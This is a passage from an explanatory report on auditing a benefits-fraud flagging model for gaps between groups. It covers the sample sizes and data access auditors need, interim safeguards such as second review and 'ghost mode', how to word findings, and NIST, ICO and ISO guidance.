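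Pitsiorlas and colleagues also report that fixed samples gave the right answer in 95% to 100% of audits. In the hardest cases, though, the fixed sample was the entire pool they had used to calculate the right answer, so the two answers had to match.

Many follow-up audits will end without a verdict, especially when the gap is close to the tolerance. The agency should decide in advance how long it will collect data and what it will do if the result is inconclusive. Otherwise it will tend to continue whatever it is already doing. It might commit to keeping a second review of every flag for home investigations, and to annual monitoring for reminder letters.

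### What data do the auditors need?

Outside auditors often can't run the tests in the table because the agency controls the data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much limited access to data affects an audit. They trained models to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health insurance coverage in New York, and measured racial gaps using complete data. They then degraded the data in several ways and compared the results.

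The least intrusive form of access was often enough to measure a gap. In this form, an agency publishes four counts for each group (correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and people correctly not flagged), with random noise added to protect individuals. Zaccour and colleagues found that such tables rarely mislead auditors unless the sample is small or the noise is very strong. In the running example, a moderate privacy setting would typically move group B's precision by about 2 points, less than half its sampling error. Noise ten times as strong would move it by about 20 points and make the table useless.

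Small samples of individual records were less reliable. When the true difference in flag rates was 7 points, the wrong group appeared to have the higher rate in more than 10% of results from samples of 1,000 people and 25% of those from samples of 500. Sampling error alone should cause this in only about 1% and 5% of results, respectively. The rest probably comes from the study's method, which resampled each sample and retrained the model on many different splits of the data. Still, measuring precision requires larger samples than measuring flag rates, because only flagged people count, and a sample of 1,000 people with a flag rate of 10% contains only 100 of them.

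If auditors run the model on data that lack an important input, a large gap can look small or disappear, and the auditors may not know that anything is missing. Synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing real people, did worst. Every generator understated the gaps, and one made the groups look equal whether the real gap was large or small. The large gaps in this study were artificial, but the result is a reason for caution about the earlier proposal that operators give auditors a privacy-protected imitation of their data.

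Auditors who can't see a model's decisions can try to train a copy. This required about 160% more data for the reoffending model, and it works only if the auditors know how the operator built the original. More access doesn't always reduce the data needed. Pitsiorlas and colleagues needed about 2,400 cases to detect the 9-point differences in flag rates from the model's decisions and about 700 from its raw scores, but the scores gave no consistent advantage for the differences in true positive rates.

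The four counts are enough to measure the gap and test whether chance could explain it, but not to show why it exists. To investigate causes, auditors need individual scores, outcomes and case types, and for a blind review they also need the case files. An agency that provides only counts should not describe the result as a search for causes.

### Protecting people while the cause is unknown

An agency can reduce the harm from wrong flags before it understands the gap, but most ways of doing this change the data the auditors are collecting.

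**Extra review.** A second caseworker can read each file before anyone visits a claimant. Suppose the reviewers drop 25 of group B's 100 flags, and 20 of those 25 were wrong. Precision among the remaining flags is 55 out of 75, or 73%. An auditor who saw only those flags would think the problem had gone, although the model is unchanged. The agency should therefore log every original flag and check a random sample of the ones that reviewers drop.

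**Raising the threshold** reduces wrong flags in both groups but misses more true cases. It also removes the weak cases near the current threshold, which auditors need to tell a single standard from a double standard. In the earlier comparison, flags well above the threshold were correct 80% of the time in both groups under either explanation. If the agency raised the threshold enough to leave only those flags, the gap would vanish whether or not there was a double standard. The auditors should compare flags near the current threshold before anyone changes it.

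**Suspending the system** prevents further harm from its flags, but whatever replaces it may be worse, as Amsterdam's caseworkers may have been. Suspension also stops the supply of investigated flags, but the agency can continue to score cases without acting on the scores, which the ICO calls "ghost mode", and have reviewers check a sample. The agency should keep the suspended version of the model and its logs so that auditors can still test them.

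The agency can also test an interim measure while introducing it. If it can't review every flag immediately, it can choose at random which ones get a second reading, then compare their outcomes with those of the other flags to see how well the review works. Comparing precision before and after the change would be less reliable, because an unusually large gap may shrink anyway.

### Reporting the finding

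For the running example, the auditors' report might read:

> Flags were correct for 280 of 400 people in group A (70%) and 60 of 100 people in group B (60%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to 20.6. The audit had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. The auditors removed inputs one at a time and found no biased component. In a trial, the same search found 12 of 20 planted faults. Flags on complex files are correct less often, and group B has more of these files. This difference accounts for the whole gap in the sample, but the auditors do not know whether staff caused the extra complexity. They have not tested whether investigators judge both groups by the same standard, or measured how many true cases the system misses. From 1 February, a second caseworker will read every complex file before a home visit. The head of investigations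 will publish the results of a blind review of 100 closed files by 30 April. If the review is inconclusive, the second reading will continue.

"We found no evidence of bias" would be accurate for the component search but would omit its 60% detection rate. "The difference was not statistically significant" would omit that a 20-point gap is possible. Young and Matthews report the smallest difference their tests could detect alongside their estimates. They also saved every model response before scoring it so that they could regenerate every figure. An agency can do the same with its counts and code, though usually not with its case files.

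Current guidance supports most of this, but with varying force. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and under revision. The *Measure* section of its companion playbook recommends documenting the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, which would cover the list of untested explanations. The playbook's section on managing risk allows an organisation to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. An agency could therefore follow the framework and leave the gap in place, provided it documented that choice.

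The ICO is more specific about who is responsible, expecting senior managers to approve the approach to discrimination risk and answer for it. In its toolkit, it asks organisations to log complaints and look for patterns in them. ICO's *Discrimination and bias* also calls for retesting on new data before launch to confirm the results. The ICO is reviewing parts of this guidance after a change in the law. In March 2026 it published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI.

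The international standards bodies require the most explanation. Their technical specification on unwanted bias, ISO/IEC (2024), requires organisations that follow it to set tolerances before an evaluation and justify them. If a system is correct less often for some groups, the organisation must tell the people concerned and "provide an explanation for the difference". This is sensible, but it could encourage an agency to present the first plausible cause as the answer. An agency that does not know the cause should say so, list which explanations it has and has not tested, and give a deadline for testing the rest.
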